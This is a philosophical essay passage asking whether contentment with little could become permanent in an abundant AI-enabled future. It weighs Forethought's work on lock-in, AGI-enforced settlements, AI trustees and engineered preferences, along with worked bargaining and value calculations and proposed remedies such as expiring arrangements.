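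Forethought gives examples of wants that might never run out. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more and more shrines to himself, or want a bigger art installation than his rival's. These examples show why it isn't enough to reply that wants grow. A man who wants his thousandth shrine has enormous wants, but he may be no closer to wanting friendship or knowledge. Similarly, Asha could use her new wealth to give her brother a much grander shop.

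Some people want little for reasons other than a lack of goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that slavery and the subjugation of women came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and that even the victims often didn't see that these arrangements were wrong. Other small wants might persist because, as Ruan points out, some things would stay scarce. A woman who defers to her husband to keep her neighbours' respect would still need their respect if food and housing were free.

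Abundance may also do little to give people a purpose. In Gallup surveys of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Stevenson cites research that attributes this to religion, since the difference disappears once researchers account for how religious people are. She concludes that income alone does very little for meaning. The optimist therefore can't assume that very rich people will find larger aims. The findings also weaken the critic's case, because people who have little can evidently still have a purpose.

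The optimist's best reply is that free people can revise their wants. People in common-sense utopia can see many ways of life and join any of them. Forethought also expects that AI could let each person simulate how her views would develop over millions of years of reflection, but it doubts that many people would act on the results. A man might buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that endless moral reflection would lead him to spend the money on strangers. A contented woman has even less reason to consult a wiser version of herself, because nothing seems wrong.

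Still, not everyone has to revise her wants at once. Suppose 60% of people have shrunken wants, and in each generation a tenth of the families affected outgrow them for good. After *n* generations the share still affected is

60% × 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 7% after twenty generations, or roughly five hundred years. That is a long time for the people concerned but a small part of a future lasting millions of years. The critic therefore needs more than reluctance to change. She needs something that brings the rate of revision close to zero.

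### How small wants could become permanent

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses several technologies that might do this. It borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. People may still be able to change a feature that is locked in under this definition. Forethought thinks that in some of the most important cases, people with power could change course but never will. A society of contented people could be one of these cases.

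One route to this future is a settlement that divides the world's resources according to what people want when they sign it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the same bargain can have very different results before and after people become rich. Suppose a poor woman and a rich man have to divide 1,000 units of resources. The first ten units would provide her with food, a house and a doctor, so each is worth 10 to her. Each further unit is worth only 0.01. He values every unit equally. They use Nash bargaining, a standard method that picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal.

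| When they bargain | Units she ends up with | Units he ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| While she has nothing | 10 | 990 |
| After she already has ten units | 505 | 495 |

In the early bargain, the first ten units give her nearly everything she cares about, so the method gives him the rest. Judged by her wants at the time, she loses little, since 505 units would be worth only about 5% more to her than ten. But if she or her grandchildren later want something that takes a great many resources, he will already own those resources. She can end up in this position just by signing while her urgent needs outweigh everything else, even if she never talked herself out of wanting anything, as the fox did with the grapes.

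Ordinary treaties lapse or lose their force, but AGI could enforce this one indefinitely. According to Forethought, a dominant power could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then give the AGI control of the police and the army. It could store copies in several places and check later versions against the original. Two countries could enforce a treaty between them in much the same way. Forethought isn't confident that anyone will do this, but thinks such events are likely enough within the lifetimes of people alive now to be worth preparing for.

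Individuals could have a similar effect with standing instructions. Suppose Asha's brother tells an AI trustee to manage the family's money, pay for the sons' degrees and the daughters' weddings, and carry on after he dies. A human trustee would eventually retire, and her successor might read the instructions more generously. An AI trustee could apply them unchanged for three centuries. Ruan warns that an AI delegate may also gradually narrow a person's ability to revise her aims. One trust would do little harm if the daughters had plenty of other money to pay for their studies, but millions of similar trusts could preserve the customs of the generation that set them up.

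Parents might also choose what their children are disposed to want. Parents already try to do this, but children often disagree with them, and Forethought thinks this disagreement may be one way moral views improve. It expects people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the digital beings they create, and probably of their biological children. A loving father might choose a daughter who is easily pleased, since she would rarely be disappointed. If she also valued contentment above everything, she would probably make the same choice for her own children. People could then almost completely stop revising their values, without anyone intending harm. But parents want different things for their children, and many would surely choose curiosity or ambition. A whole society would stay content with little only if most parents made the same choice or a government made it for them.

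Adults could do this to themselves too. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might engineer their own preferences and their children's so that they are highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". The desire machine is an extreme case, but a milder change would be enough. A man could make himself love his small flat and his card games, and also make himself want never to lose this love. Forethought calls such preferences self-protective. He would still be free to undo the change, but given his new desires, he would not want to.

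Any of these routes could make small wants last, but none of them favours small wants. A constitution could also guarantee every girl an education for a million years, and parents could make their children restless. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a published response to the series of essays, makes a similar objection to *Persistent Path-Dependence*. It accepts that events this century could have lasting effects but says there is little evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects would be good. For example, people who live for thousands of years might keep the same values, or they might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. So the critic has shown that shrunken wants could persist under abundance, but not that they probably would. She has most reason to worry about the early settlement, because the people who sign it may still be poor.

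### How much would be lost?

Suppose that a share *a* of people have shrunken wants, that a share *b* of these cases persist from one generation to the next without end, and that each person affected loses a share *d* of the value her life would otherwise have had. Suppose also that common-sense utopia would be worth 0.8 if nobody's wants had shrunk, and that its value falls in proportion to the average loss. Then

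*V* = 0.8 × (1 − *a* × *b* × *d*).

| Invented case | *a* | *b* | *d* | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most families outgrow their small wants | 60% | 10% | 50% | 0.78 |
| None do | 60% | 100% | 50% | 0.56 |
| None do, but a modest life is nearly as good | 60% | 100% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Everyone's wants have shrunk for good | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.40 |

The future stops being mostly great only if *a* × *b* × *d* exceeds 0.375, so the critic needs high figures for all three. But Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to the 50% line, and a loss can be very large even if the future remains mostly great. The difference between the first two rows is about 0.22, which on their definition is as bad as moving 22 percentage points of probability from the best feasible future to extinction.

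The formula may also be too lenient. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future could be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Five factors that each score 0.5 would give a value of only about 0.03. If growth or achievement were one of the factors, a contented society that scored 0.1 on it would lose nine-tenths of its value, however well it did on the others. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative. This is a serious gap in general, but it matters less here because few people would think a world of contented card players worse than no world. The larger problem is that the model doesn't settle whether achievement should be one of the factors.

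The size of *d* depends on the theory of wellbeing. It is zero for a desire theorist who counts actual wants. An objective-list theorist could put it quite high if the contented people have no knowledge, friendship or achievement, but people who want little can still have close friends.

Hedonists could find fault with common-sense utopia even though everyone in it is wonderfully happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best possible experiences may be many times better than ordinary good ones. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because it relies on memory and an intense experience need not be a good one. But if the best experiences are that much better, a hedonist will think that ambitious people miss out on them too. Scientists and poets may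 be as unwilling as Asha to become what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", and their reluctance need not come from deprivation.

People who want little might also leave more for everyone else. Forethought imagines a deal in which people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while those who want as much total wellbeing as possible use all the other galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine. Under this deal, even a very high *d* in the Milky Way would hardly affect the total on a view that counts every life. Modest wants would reduce the future's value most if people with such wants controlled everything, or if they banned goods they didn't value, as Forethought fears majorities might.

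### Whose standard?

A man in common-sense utopia might fish in the mornings, play cards in the afternoons and look after his grandchildren. He has heard of people who spend centuries on mathematics and wishes them well. A critic may say that he could have had a far better life, but he can ask who decided that. She may answer that *he* would have wanted more in better circumstances, but his circumstances are already about as good as anyone has described. If she appeals to what he would want with more knowledge or a better character, she takes on the problems of extrapolated wants. If she appeals to a list of objective goods, she should say so and defend the list, because the claim that his wants have adapted then adds little to her argument.

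Moorhouse and MacAskill don't offer a standard of their own. They say they don't mean to assume the right answers to the moral questions they raise, and that there is often no safe option that is great on every reasonable view. They also warn that a society could become so anxious about moral error that it turned meddlesome and stifled the freedom it needs to improve. *The case for trying to make good futures better* endorses their series, though its author now works for Forethought. But one can agree that good futures could be much better without knowing whether the fisherman's life needs improving.

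The fisherman and the man who engineered his own permanent love of cards are both content, and their afternoons might look the same to an observer. But if fishing turned out to be a mistake, the fisherman could come to see this and stop, while the other man has made sure that he never will. So the critic can object to the permanence without ranking fishing below mathematics. A strict desire theorist may ask why the ability to change matters to someone who will never want to use it. The best answer is that people have often been wrong about what was good for them, and a person who can't reconsider can't correct such a mistake.

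### Guarantees, examples and expiry dates

Ruan includes the ability to reconsider one's wants in what an economy should provide. She defines the value of a system or policy as the difference it makes to what people and communities are durably able to do and be, compared with what would have happened without it. She counts physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and considers who gains and who loses. People also need meaningful options, the freedom to refuse or leave, and the ability to revise their own goals. Ruan sets minimums, and gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below them, so a great deal of convenient entertainment couldn't compensate a community for losing its basic health or autonomy.

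On this proposal, Asha's family trust would be at fault if it left the daughters unable to study, whether or not any of them wanted to. The fisherman would be doing fine as long as he had real alternatives, and the man who made his love of cards permanent would have lost something valuable. These verdicts are sensible, and they don't require an official to decide how people should spend their time. But Ruan hasn't yet given her framework a formula or tested it against data. She leaves the choice of floors and weights to open procedures in which the people affected take part and can challenge the result. Both of Robeyns's worries about capabilities therefore apply to her proposal too. People who expect little may set the floors too low, and they may leave real opportunities unused.

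Showing people other lives could help with that. Common-sense utopia already has many cultures they could see. Films like those in Doba can sometimes raise the hopes of people who are able to act on them, and under abundance nearly everyone would be. Examples also leave the choice to the person who sees them. But they would do little for someone who never sees them, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that people could put lasting limits on the information that reaches them or others. Nor would examples help a child whose parents had made her indifferent to other ways of life. Protecting her requires an earlier limit on what parents may make permanent.

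Temporary arrangements deal most directly with lock-in. The poor woman in the bargaining example would be much safer if the deal expired after thirty years and both sides had to renegotiate. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives another reason to wait, since people with better AI advice might write better treaties about space than anyone could now. But someone may take advantage of the delay. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, which supports keeping options open in space, warns that a country or company could grab unowned resources in the solar system and turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority. A temporary settlement would therefore need strict rules about who may take what in the meantime, even though it left the final division open.

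The three remedies work best together, because a right to renegotiate does little for a woman who is still hungry or can't imagine asking for more. A government could let Asha's brother set up his trust on the condition that it expires after one generation unless his grown children renew it. The daughters would need their own income by then, so that they could refuse without losing their homes, and they should have met women who had used such money to study. If they still chose to spend the money on weddings, the trustee could pay for them and ask their own daughters the same question thirty years later.
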